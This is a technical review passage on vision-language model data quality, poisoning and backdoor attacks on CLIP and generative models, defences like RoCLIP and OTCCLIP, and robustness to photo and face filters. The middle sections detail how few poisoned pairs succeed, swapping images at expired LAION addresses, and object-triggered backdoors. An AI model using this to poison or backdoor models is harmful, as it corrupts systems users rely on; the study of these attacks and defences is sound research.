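A generative VLM can also judge the caption. Wang and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write captions of all four grades for a varied sample of 40,000 web pictures, and trained a small VLM called UniFilter to predict the grade. They then used each of several filters to select 30% of the same 128 million pairs, and trained one generative VLM on each selection. The filters included DFN, a match-score filter based on a CLIP model with extra training on good captions, and MLM-Filter, an earlier VLM that can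 score four different qualities. The table shows each trained VLM's score on questions about pictures.

| Filter | Average of five tests | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| MLM-Filter, semantic understanding | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| DFN | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| MLM-Filter, object detail | 29.4 | 31.6 |
| MLM-Filter, match with the picture | 30.2 | 31.6 |
| MLM-Filter, quality of the text | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| UniFilter | 31.3 | 32.5 |

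UniFilter had the best average score, 2.6 points above DFN's, and processed pairs about as fast. The filter for well-written captions did better on TextVQA, where the questions require reading, although Wang and colleagues write that UniFilter beat the other filters on all five tests. They did not include a model trained on unfiltered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps.

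A strict filter can also remove correct but unusual pairs. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a series of models, each helping to choose the data for the next. Its final mixture favours likely pairs but keeps a wide variety.

### Rewriting captions by machine

Filtering throws away good pictures with bad captions. A generative vision-language model can write new captions for them instead, and these usually contain more detail. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), machine-written captions mentioned on average 20 times as many test-set classes as the original web text. Models trained on them were better at marking out objects, probably in part because the captions named more of them.

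In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), a CLIP model trained on 150 million pairs with machine-written captions did slightly better than one trained on two billion pairs chosen by DFN. It scored 52.5% against 51.9% on COCO and 77.9% against 77.3% on Flickr, two tests of matching pictures with captions. These tests may favour the model trained on rewritten captions, because people wrote the COCO and Flickr captions to describe what is visible, and machine captions do the same.

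Rewriting captions can lose information too. The original text might name the railway station where a clock hangs, while a captioning model that sees only the picture may write "a large clock in a hall". The model also adds its own mistakes, which are likely to be systematic. If it regularly calls barometers clocks, thousands of new captions will contain that error, whereas the errors in the web text would have varied.

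### Why deliberate mismatches are so much more efficient

Systematic errors are also what makes poisoning work. In the contrastive loss, take the half that compares one picture's vector *x* with all the captions in the batch. Differentiating it shows that a training step pushes *x* in the direction

$$y-\sum_j p_j\,y_j$$

where *y* is the vector of the picture's own caption and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model currently gives to caption *j*. The picture moves towards its own caption and away from the captions that the model considers likely.

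Suppose that there are *n* wrong captions and that each gives a push of length one. If the average cosine similarity between two pushes is *ρ*, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}$$

A hundred unrelated captions have a *ρ* of about 0, so their total is only 10. A hundred captions about taxis might have a *ρ* of 0.5, which gives a total of 71. Random mismatches are also spread over many pictures, so they rarely affect the same one twice. An attacker's pairs all use the same picture, and the data may contain no correct caption for it. Correct captions for pictures of other clocks affect that picture only indirectly.

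The false captions could instead change the text encoder and leave the picture's vector unchanged. Carlini and Terzis explain that this is less likely when the captions vary, because moving one picture's vector is simpler than moving the vectors of many different captions.

If between 3% and 20% of Conceptual Captions is mismatched, the collection contains roughly 100,000 to 660,000 accidental errors, yet models trained on it still work. Carlini and Terzis needed only three deliberate errors to change the answer for one picture in 40% of their models. An attacker's goal is much easier to reach, because accidental errors would have to affect many pictures to lower average accuracy noticeably.

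### How few poisoned pairs are enough?

The table combines the results of Carlini and Terzis with those of a later test on a much larger collection. In every row except the last, the attacker wants the model to answer with one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Training data | What the attacker wants | Poisoned pairs | Share of data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | Wrong class for one picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
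| YFCC, 15 million | Wrong class for one picture | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | Wrong class for any picture with a small pattern | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| LAION-400M | Wrong class for one picture | 1,000 per picture | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 pictures |
| LAION-400M | Safety filter blocks a harmless picture | 1,000 per picture | 0.00025% | 9 of 10 pictures |

None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so a developer who tested only accuracy on ordinary pictures would not notice the attack. In the backdoor experiments, the pattern covered less than 1% of the picture. The model normally gave two unrelated pictures a similarity of about 0.1, but it gave them 0.78 when both had the pattern, because it had learned to treat the pattern as the most important thing in the picture.

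Adding clean data did not reliably weaken the attack. With 300 poisoned pairs, a backdoor worked about equally well whether the collection had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened when the collection had more than one million pairs. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on an image model with one million weights, worked on some with five million, and worked consistently on those with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis did not test larger models, so the trend might not continue in today's models.

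Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, ran the test on LAION-400M. The reported 60% success rate means that the attack worked for six of the ten chosen pictures in a single trained model, not in 60% of training runs. With only ten pictures, the true rate could be from about a quarter to almost nine tenths. The experiment still answers an objection to the earlier one, which had used far less data and assumed that the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues changed only the pictures and kept the original captions.

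That restriction reflects how such collections are distributed. LAION publishes captions and links, and each user downloads the pictures separately. A web address can change owners after the list comes out, and the new owner can put a different picture there. Carlini and colleagues estimated that gaining control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's pictures would have cost about $60 in 2023. That is 40 times the share used for each picture in their test, in which they changed pictures only in their own copy of the data.

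LAION's makers ran their match-score filter before publication, so it cannot detect a picture that changes later. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the file changes, its hash no longer matches the published one. Maintainers of six of the collections they studied adopted the recommendation. Checking hashes also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format, and it offers no protection if the picture was already malicious when the collection was made.

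Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks in Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M and found none. One suspicious address belonged to a company that answered every request with an advertisement.

### RoCLIP: giving pictures other captions

In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) report that removing poorly matched pairs before training was an ineffective defence when they trained CLIP from scratch. This defence also requires a second CLIP model that is known to be clean. Their own method, RoCLIP, changes the training instead.

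It relies on the tendency of networks to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, the vector of a clock with a caption about taxis is still far from the taxi captions, and RoCLIP uses this period to separate the two:

1. Keep a pool of captions from other pairs, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset.
2. In every third pass through the data, make a random change to each picture, such as cropping it or altering its colours. Then find the caption in the pool whose vector is closest.
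3. Train the model to match the picture with that caption instead of its own.
4. After each batch, add the batch's captions to the pool and remove the oldest ones.
5. In the other passes, use the ordinary loss with randomly changed pictures and captions.

For picture *i* and pool *P*, the new caption is

$$m(i)=\arg\min_{p\in P}\lVert x_i-y_p\rVert$$

The closest caption is the one with the highest cosine similarity. A clean photograph of a clock will usually get another caption about clocks. The poisoned photograph of a clock will probably get a clock caption or a random one, but rarely one about taxis. The attacker's pairs therefore no longer push the model in the same direction in every pass.

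Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 16 target pictures. The attack on single pictures succeeded for 15 of the 16 targets (93.75%) against ordinary CLIP and for 2 (12.5%) against RoCLIP. RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%.

The effect on ordinary accuracy was mixed. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1% on ImageNet and from 70.5% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. Yang and colleagues describe the zero-shot results as similar overall, but a drop of almost a third is large for anyone who wants to classify ImageNet pictures without further training.

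A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs shows which part of the method does what.

| Method | Attack on single pictures | Backdoor | CIFAR-10, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Random changes only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The random changes account for the whole gain in accuracy and most of the protection. Adding the pool to them stopped the remaining attacks but lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. A developer could reasonably prefer the random changes alone if the risk of an attack is low.

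Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add up to 1% of the training pairs and knows the model's design and settings, but cannot interfere with the training. When 1% of the pairs were poisoned, they used the pool in every second pass and kept the attack's success rate at 12.5%, with lower accuracy on some tasks. They also tried to evade the defence by confusing similar classes, such as dogs and cats, since a picture of a dog may already be close to captions about cats. RoCLIP remained effective, but they tested only eight such pairs of classes.

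### Matching patches with words

RoCLIP compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, which can miss details. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTCCLIP, a method that also gives each picture a new caption from a pool, but chooses it by comparing individual patches with individual words.

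Optimal transport is the mathematical problem of moving goods from several warehouses to several shops as cheaply as possible. Here the patches are the warehouses and the words are the shops. Let *S<sub>uv</sub>* be the similarity between patch *u* and word *v*. The cost of linking them is *C<sub>uv</sub>* = 1 − *S<sub>uv</sub>*, and *T<sub>uv</sub>* is the weight moved from the patch to the word. The total cost is

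$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

where all of a patch's weight must go somewhere and every word must receive its full share. These conditions prevent one well-matched word from deciding the result. The actual method adds a term that depends on the entropy of *T*, which allows a fast approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of *T*. The picture gets the caption with the highest value of 1 − *M*.

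In an invented example, a picture has one patch showing a clock and one showing a wall, each with half the weight. For the caption "clock, wall", the two correct links between words and patches have mismatches of 0.2 and 0.3, and the other links have much larger ones. The plan with the smallest total mismatch has a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For "taxi, kerb", the best links have mismatches of 0.8 and 0.7, so the total is 0.75 and the score is 0.25.

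OTCCLIP then trains on the new pairs with the usual contrastive loss and two others. One lowers the transport cost between a picture's patches and the words of its new caption. The other preserves the relationships among the patches and among the words, which stay the same even when a picture is paired with the wrong text.

The next table gives results for one million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The backdoor is a pattern blended into the whole picture. SafeCLIP, another defence, matches pictures with captions only for pairs it classifies as safe. The accuracy columns show averages over ten datasets.

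| Method | Attack on single pictures | Backdoor | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 99.3% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| RoCLIP | 56.25% | 23.7% | 9.3% | 54.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 5.5% | 11.7% | 51.3% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0.3% | 13.1% | 56.7% |

OTCCLIP had the best result in every column. Zhang and colleagues say it reduced attack success to 0% on all their datasets, but their figures show 6.25% for attacks on single pictures in the MSCOCO collection. Replacing the patch-and-word comparison with CLIP's ordinary similarity raised the attack success rate on Conceptual Captions from 0% to 12.5%, so the detailed comparison contributes to the protection.

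The accuracy comparison is less certain. The figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those Yang and colleagues published, so they were probably copied from that study, in which the models trained for 24 passes through the data. OTCCLIP trained for 32 passes, so some of its advantage could come from the longer training.

RoCLIP's 56.25% is also much worse than the 12.5% that Yang and colleagues reported with 1% of the pairs poisoned. Zhang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share in their attacks on single pictures, though they give it as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. They may have used different settings for RoCLIP. The size of OTCCLIP's lead is uncertain until someone else repeats the comparison.

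Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training method but can only add pairs. Both defences depend on the pool being mostly clean. If an attacker could fill it with false captions, the closest caption might well be false.

A larger problem is that both groups trained their models on at most a million pairs. Without further training, the models classified about 10% or less of ImageNet images correctly, compared with around 70% for the models in Apple's experiment on written words. OTCCLIP also has to solve a transport problem for each comparison, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation could limit its use on large datasets. Neither study shows how much the defences would reduce the accuracy of a model trained on billions of pairs.

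### Backdoors in generative models

Generative VLMs can also have backdoors, and the attacker can choose a whole phrase as the output instead of a class. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks triggered by visible patterns, barely visible pixel changes, or physical objects. One of them, Shadowcast, poisons training data so that the model spreads misinformation.

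Shen and colleagues study two kinds of backdoor that need no added pattern. In one, the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a surfboard. The model describes most pictures normally but inserts a fixed phrase whenever the object is clearly visible. In the other, the model consistently misnames one kind of thing, such as calling cats dogs, even though the data used to create the backdoor contained no examples of cats. The attacker does this by changing, during training, how the model represents concepts internally.

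These attacks reportedly had high success rates on BLIP-2, LLaVA 1.5 and a small Qwen2.5-VL model, with a moderate effect on ordinary performance. Defences that clean the picture before the model receives it are poorly suited to this kind of backdoor, because the picture contains nothing unusual to remove.

Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls both the training data and the training process, which is far more power than Carlini and Terzis assumed. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest supplier of a finished model than a stranger who puts pictures on the web. RoCLIP and OTCCLIP would not help against this attacker, who could leave them out of training.

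Generative VLMs might also inherit a backdoor from a poisoned image encoder. When Carlini and Terzis trained a linear probe on a poisoned encoder's output, attacks on single pictures worked with the probe whenever they worked in zero-shot classification, but backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification sometimes failed with the probe. A language model uses an encoder's output in a more complicated way than a linear probe does, so these results suggest a risk for generative VLMs but do not measure it.

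## Do photo filters and cartoon effects break recognition?

Photo filters lowered the accuracy of older image classifiers by between a few and almost 30 percentage points. In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied 20 common Instagram filters to every ImageNet picture to create ImageNet-Instagram. Each filter changes some mix of contrast, brightness and colour but leaves the objects in place. ResNet50, a network trained on the unfiltered pictures, correctly classified 76.13% of the unfiltered validation pictures and an average of 67.22% of the filtered ones.

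Accuracy fell by 29 points with the Toaster filter and by 21 with Gotham, which removes colour. It fell by 5 even with the 1977 filter, which changes the colours only slightly. The ten most harmful filters lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average and the other ten by about 4.

Wu and colleagues also compared the output of the network's last block of convolutional layers for filtered and unfiltered pictures. Generally, the more a filter changed this output, the more it reduced accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it gave the group an idea for a fix.

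ResNet50 is a 2015 design, and this version was trained only on ImageNet's labelled images. The figures therefore describe an earlier generation of classifiers and provide little evidence about models trained on hundreds of millions of varied web pictures.

### Undoing a filter inside the network

A layer of a convolutional network produces many feature maps, or channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present in each part of the picture. Programs that repaint a photograph in another style often work by rescaling and shifting these maps. Wu and colleagues tried to do the reverse. Their method relies on instance normalisation, which changes channel *x<sub>i</sub>* to

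$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+\beta_i$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the channel's mean and standard deviation in that picture, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* and *β<sub>i</sub>* set a new spread and mean.

Suppose that a filter has changed the channel from *x* to *ax* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. Its mean is now *aμ* + *b* and its standard deviation is *aσ*, so

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

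and the filter's effect cancels out. Real filters have more complicated effects, so the cancellation is only approximate. Normalising also erases the channel's original mean and spread, which may have helped the network recognise the object. The right *γ* and *β* depend on the filter, so the de-stylisation module predicts them for each picture:

1. A separate, fixed network (VGG) encodes the filtered picture.
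2. A small network with five layers converts this code into a *γ* and a *β* for each channel.
3. The classifier normalises its feature maps with these values after two of its early blocks, and adds the result to the original maps.

The addition in the last step protects what the classifier has already learned. When the group left it out of a simpler version of the method, accuracy fell to 36%.

The module raised ResNet50's average accuracy on filtered pictures from 67.2% to 71.4%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the filters. It was trained on a small sample, with around six pictures per class for each filter. Retraining all of ResNet50 on the same sample reached 72.5%, and retraining it on the full filtered collection reached 74.5%.

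The module's advantage over retraining was on classes missing from the sample. When the sample covered only half of the classes, retraining lowered accuracy on the other half from 67.6% to 60.0%, while the module raised it to 71.4%. This suggests that the module learned something about the filters themselves, and that the retrained network partly lost its ability to recognize classes it was no longer trained on.

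### Texture or shape?

The leading explanation for failures on restyled pictures is that networks rely more on texture than on shape. It comes from an experiment by Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, described in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin, or an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape, while four networks tended to classify the pictures by texture. ResNet-50 typically classifies by texture in 70% to 80% of such trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

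Texture is easy for a network to learn because far more pixels show texture than outlines, and the first layers detect small local features. Two members of the Tübingen group built a network that classified each small patch of a picture separately and added up the results, ignoring how the patches were arranged. It was surprisingly accurate, so a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs without learning what whole objects look like.

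Geirhos and colleagues then retrained their networks on pictures repainted with irrelevant textures. The networks began to rely more on shape and got better at classifying noisy pictures, although they had not trained on noise.

This explanation fits cartoon effects well, since they replace fine texture with flat colour and keep the outlines. It fits Instagram's colour filters less well, because a tinted photograph of a cat still shows both the shape and the fur. The shift in feature maps that Wu and colleagues measured explains the effect of those filters more directly.

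#### Problems with the test

Researchers usually summarise the result of such a test, known as a cue-conflict test, with a single number:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the ratio ignores all other answers. A network that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

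This matters because the original test pictures are very hard for networks. When convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. People had trouble too. They agreed less about the textures (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the shapes (0.73).

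Kim and colleagues made a new test with 6,000 pictures from 20 classes. People can recognise half of the classes mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other half mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The test shows each cue in a pure form and measures how high the network ranks the right class among all its classes:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

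The picture adds 1/2 to the sum if the network ranks "clock" second and 1/100 if it ranks "clock" hundredth. The preference for texture is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

An ordinary ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the old one. This suggests that the network can use shape about as well as texture. But the new test shows the two cues separately, so it doesn't measure which one the network would follow if they conflicted. The new figure therefore does not refute the finding that ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

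*Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the misleading texture from the background of the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on restyled pictures did. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because texture has less influence, even if the network is no better at recognising shapes.

#### What later models changed

Contrastive models seem to rely more on shape than on texture. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP models, and three of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions. All six clearly favoured shape on the new test, while the old test found this preference in only one of the OpenCLIP models. In both families, models that were more sensitive to either shape or texture also tended to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures more accurately, so texture is still useful to them.

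Training methods affect a network's preference for shape even when its design stays the same. In a comparison of 32 ResNet-50 models, distorting texture or mixing pictures together during training increased this preference on the new test. Training against tiny pixel perturbations did not, although it had produced a large increase on the old test.

Other groups report similar shifts from very different kinds of training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that using language to guide a vision model's training moves the model from texture towards shape on small pictures from TinyImageNet. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how human vision develops. Both measure shape bias with cue-conflict pictures, so the problems with that kind of test apply to them too.

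A preference for shape should help a model recognise cartoons, but it does not guarantee recognition, because a cartoonist can change an object's proportions and make its shape misleading too.

### Cartoons and sketches

Generative VLMs make more mistakes when they describe restyled photographs. In *SAVER*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2025) took COCO photographs with at least five labelled objects each and used an image generator to redraw them in five styles. They removed poor results by hand, which left 1,800 pictures including the originals. They asked 13 models to describe each picture in detail and counted the descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture.

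| Model | Photograph | Cartoon | Game | Graffiti | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3% | 25.3% | 14.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 26.7% | 43.3% | 31.7% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 19.7% | 42.7% | 30.3% | 39.3% | 30.7% | 35.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 24.7% | 36.5% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 31.2% | 30.5% |

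Cartoons were the hardest style on average. Li and colleagues describe the increase in errors as consistent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro invented objects in fewer descriptions of game-style pictures and sketches than of photographs. This may be partly because it mentioned fewer objects. Invented objects made up a slightly larger share of all the objects it mentioned for sketches (7.0%) than for photographs (6.2%).

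A model that correctly describes a kitchen, a table and a cat but adds a cup that isn't there has made an error in this test, so these figures do not measure how often models fail to recognise the main subject. The image generator may also have drawn a few shapes that do look like something else. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

Li and colleagues found that in the language model's early layers, words for real objects were strongly linked to particular parts of the picture, while words for invented objects were only weakly linked. Their method, SAVER, uses this difference as the model writes. It takes the most likely next words, finds the early layer in which the picture supports one of them most strongly, and adds that layer's scores to the final ones. They report that this reduced invented objects across models and tasks without retraining.

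Hand-drawn sketches are a different problem because they may not keep objects' positions and proportions, as a sketch made from a photograph does. A person drawing a clock may produce only a wobbly circle with two lines in it. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) found that large VLMs struggle to locate objects, count them or answer questions when given such drawings. They blame a lack of training data that combines sketches, photographs and instructions. Their model, trained on a new collection of this kind, did much better than existing VLMs, which supports the explanation.

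Some newer tests include several styles from the start. Ma and colleagues, for example, put anime and oil-painting pictures into ViSiP-Bench so that its results would not depend on one style.

### Changed colours

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative VLMs keep giving the right answer when only the colours change. They started with 493 pictures and questions that had nothing to do with colour. They made nine new versions of each picture by applying three hue shifts to the whole picture, to the object the question was about, and to the largest unrelated area. People then removed versions whose changes looked unnatural or were too small to matter.

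A picture counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original and all nine other versions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B met this standard on 74.4% of the pictures and InternVL2.5 26B on 83.0%, while LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, a very small model, met it on only 38.7%. Larger models generally did better, and asking models to reason step by step also helped.

The strict scoring makes these numbers look worse than ordinary accuracy would. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all ten versions of a picture right 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or 74%, of the time. A wrong answer for the original picture also counts as a failure, even though the new colours didn't cause it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how much damage a filter does.

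### Colour filters designed to cause errors

Instagram's designers chose filters for their appearance, but an attacker can search for a filter that makes a particular network fail. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, compared the two kinds of filter on 1,000 photographs, using the Inception-V3 network.

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
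| Unfiltered | 95.1% |
| Ordinary Nashville filter | 86.2% |
| Ordinary Toaster filter | 87.8% |
| Optimised filter in the style of Nashville | 8.7% |
| Optimised filter in the style of Toaster | 8.5% |

Zhao and colleagues write that the ordinary filters have "little impact", but Nashville almost tripled the error rate, from 4.9% to 13.8%. Toaster was much less harmful than in Wu and colleagues' study, where it lowered accuracy by 29 points. Zhao and colleagues used a different network, photographs that were easier to classify, and an imitation of the filter made for the GIMP photo editor, which may have been milder than the original.

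Their optimised filter works like the colour curves in photo-editing software. It divides the range of values in each colour channel, from 0 to 1, into *K* equal pieces. The parameter *θ<sub>k</sub>* controls how steeply the curve rises in piece *k*, and a pixel value *x* in that piece becomes

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}+\bigl(Kx-(k-1)\bigr)\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}$$

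where *θ*<sub>sum</sub> is the sum of all the parameters. If they are all equal, nothing changes. With four pieces and parameters of 3, 1, 1 and 1, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.67, so the dark areas get much brighter.

The attack starts with equal parameters. At each step it calculates how each parameter affects the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that lead. The version in the table also keeps the picture close to the chosen Instagram style. Random parameters were far less effective, even with ten times as many attempts, which helps explain why a filter chosen for its looks does so much less damage.

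The attacker needs access to the network to calculate these steps. When the attack did not push pictures towards an Instagram style, Inception-V3 misclassified 88.7% of them. Three other networks misclassified only 30% to 36% of the same pictures, although AlexNet, an older and simpler network, misclassified 62%.

These changes are plainly visible, unlike Szegedy and colleagues' pixel perturbations, so the attack relies on people accepting them as an ordinary edit. In a survey, workers chose which version of a picture they would share on social media, comparing versions made by different colour attacks. They chose the curve-based version over one made by an earlier method, ColorFool, 60% of the time, but chose it only about a third of the time over two methods that are harder to reproduce in a photo editor. The workers also saw the original picture, so the survey doesn't show whether people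 would be suspicious of a filtered picture on its own.

On CIFAR-10, training on attacked pictures raised accuracy under the colour attack from 7.1% to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 95.6% to 87.2%. Training a network to resist pixel perturbations gave little protection against the colour attack, under which its accuracy was only 16.5%.

### How do people compare?

People cope better than older networks when a picture loses most of its detail. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested people and two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, on faces of ten celebrities. Some faces were blurred and grey, and others contained only pure black and pure white. Each kind also had a version with light and dark reversed, like a photographic negative.

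| Faces | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

Blur alone did not change the comparison between people and the networks. Swapping light and dark in the blurred faces lowered people's scores by 27 points and the networks' by 72. Every outline stayed in the same place, so recognition cannot depend on shape alone. The networks seem to have depended on which parts of a face are normally light and which are dark, while people could partly work around the change.

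The results come from a conference poster. AlexNet and VGG19 date from 2012 and 2014, so the results don't show how a modern face recogniser or VLM would do. People may also have had an advantage because they knew the celebrities from many films and photographs in different lighting.

Quanta Magazine reports that the Tübingen group trained a network on one kind of noise until it classified pictures with that noise better than people did. The network then failed completely on a slightly different kind of noise that looked practically the same to people. People are better than networks mainly at handling changes they haven't been prepared for.

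### Filters on faces

A face recogniser usually decides whether two pictures show the same person. It turns each face into a vector, called an embedding, and reports a match if the vectors are similar enough. Overlay filters can interfere with this comparison by covering part of the face, and can also stop the software from detecting a face.

Hedman, Skepetzis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition*, tested face detection and recognition on 4,324 photographs of 158 celebrities. They applied nine Instagram colour filters, a dog's nose, transparent glasses, and sunglasses with 95% or 100% opacity. The table shows how often the software found a face and the equal error rate of two recognition networks, which is the error rate at the setting where a network rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one.

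| Filter | Face found | Error, ResNet34 | Error, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Instagram colours | 98.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Dog's nose | 97.8% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Transparent glasses | 84.8% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Sunglasses, 95% opaque | 89.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Sunglasses, 100% opaque | 88.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

Covering the eyes harmed recognition the most, covering the nose harmed it less, and the colour filters hardly affected it. The larger network, which was also trained on more faces, made far fewer errors with every filter. These error rates exclude pictures in which the software failed to find exactly one face, so the filters' total effect is larger than the last two columns show.

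Face detection worked worst with the transparent glasses filter, even though it leaves the eyes visible. Many of the celebrities already wore real glasses, and Hedman and colleagues suggest that the hard, artificial edges of the second pair interfered with detection.

The group also trained a network to paint the eyes back in. For the 95% opaque sunglasses, which let a little of the original picture through, this reduced ResNet34's error rate from 12.5% to 6.0%. For the fully opaque ones, it left the error rate at 14.4%, although the software now found 98.8% of the faces. The network could paint realistic eyes, but the fully opaque lenses left it no information about what the person's own eyes looked like.

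#### Does covering the mouth matter?

Studies appear to disagree about how much hiding the mouth affects face recognition. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues, 2025) reports that Botezatu and colleagues tested ten selfie filters and found that recognition suffered most when a filter covered much of the face or hid the mouth and nose. The paper says Hedman and colleagues found the opposite, that a filter covering only the mouth had little effect.

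The two studies don't contradict each other about mouths, because Hedman and colleagues did not test a filter that covers only the mouth. Their overlays were the dog's nose, the glasses and the two kinds of sunglasses, and in the description of their dataset, *LFW-Beautified* (2022), the filters likewise hide the eyes or the nose.

The two papers may still differ about which part of the face matters most, since one emphasises the eyes and the other the mouth and nose. A filter that hides the mouth and nose often covers a large area, which could account for some of its effect. A fair comparison would cover equal areas of the same faces and use the same recognition software.

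#### Warped faces and a simple repair

Ozturk and colleagues tested far more filters than earlier studies, 125 in total, from the American apps Instagram and Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu. They applied them to 3,000 controlled photographs of 1,000 people and compared each filtered face with unfiltered photographs. To measure how well a recogniser separates the same person from strangers, they used

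$$d'=\frac{m_{\text{same}}-m_{\text{different}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{same}}^2+\sigma_{\text{different}}^2)/2}}$$

where *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores for pairs of the same person and pairs of different people. A higher *d*′ means fewer mistakes. Without filters, their best recogniser scored 12.66.

Filters that warped the shape of the face impaired recognition most. The five worst Instagram filters all distorted the face drastically and had an average *d*′ of 4.59, compared with 12.06 for the five mildest. Filters that covered part of the face also impaired recognition, and colour changes had little effect, as Hedman and colleagues had found. Most of the Meitu and Pitu filters only added make-up or adjusted colours, and even Meitu's five worst averaged 8.69.

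The number of pixels a filter changed was a poor predictor of how much it harmed recognition. Recognition was better with Instagram filters that altered 60% to 80% of the pixels (average *d*′ of 11.37) than with those that altered fewer than 20% (7.99). A tint changes nearly every pixel without moving the eyes or jaw, whereas a small distortion can change the proportions that identify a person.

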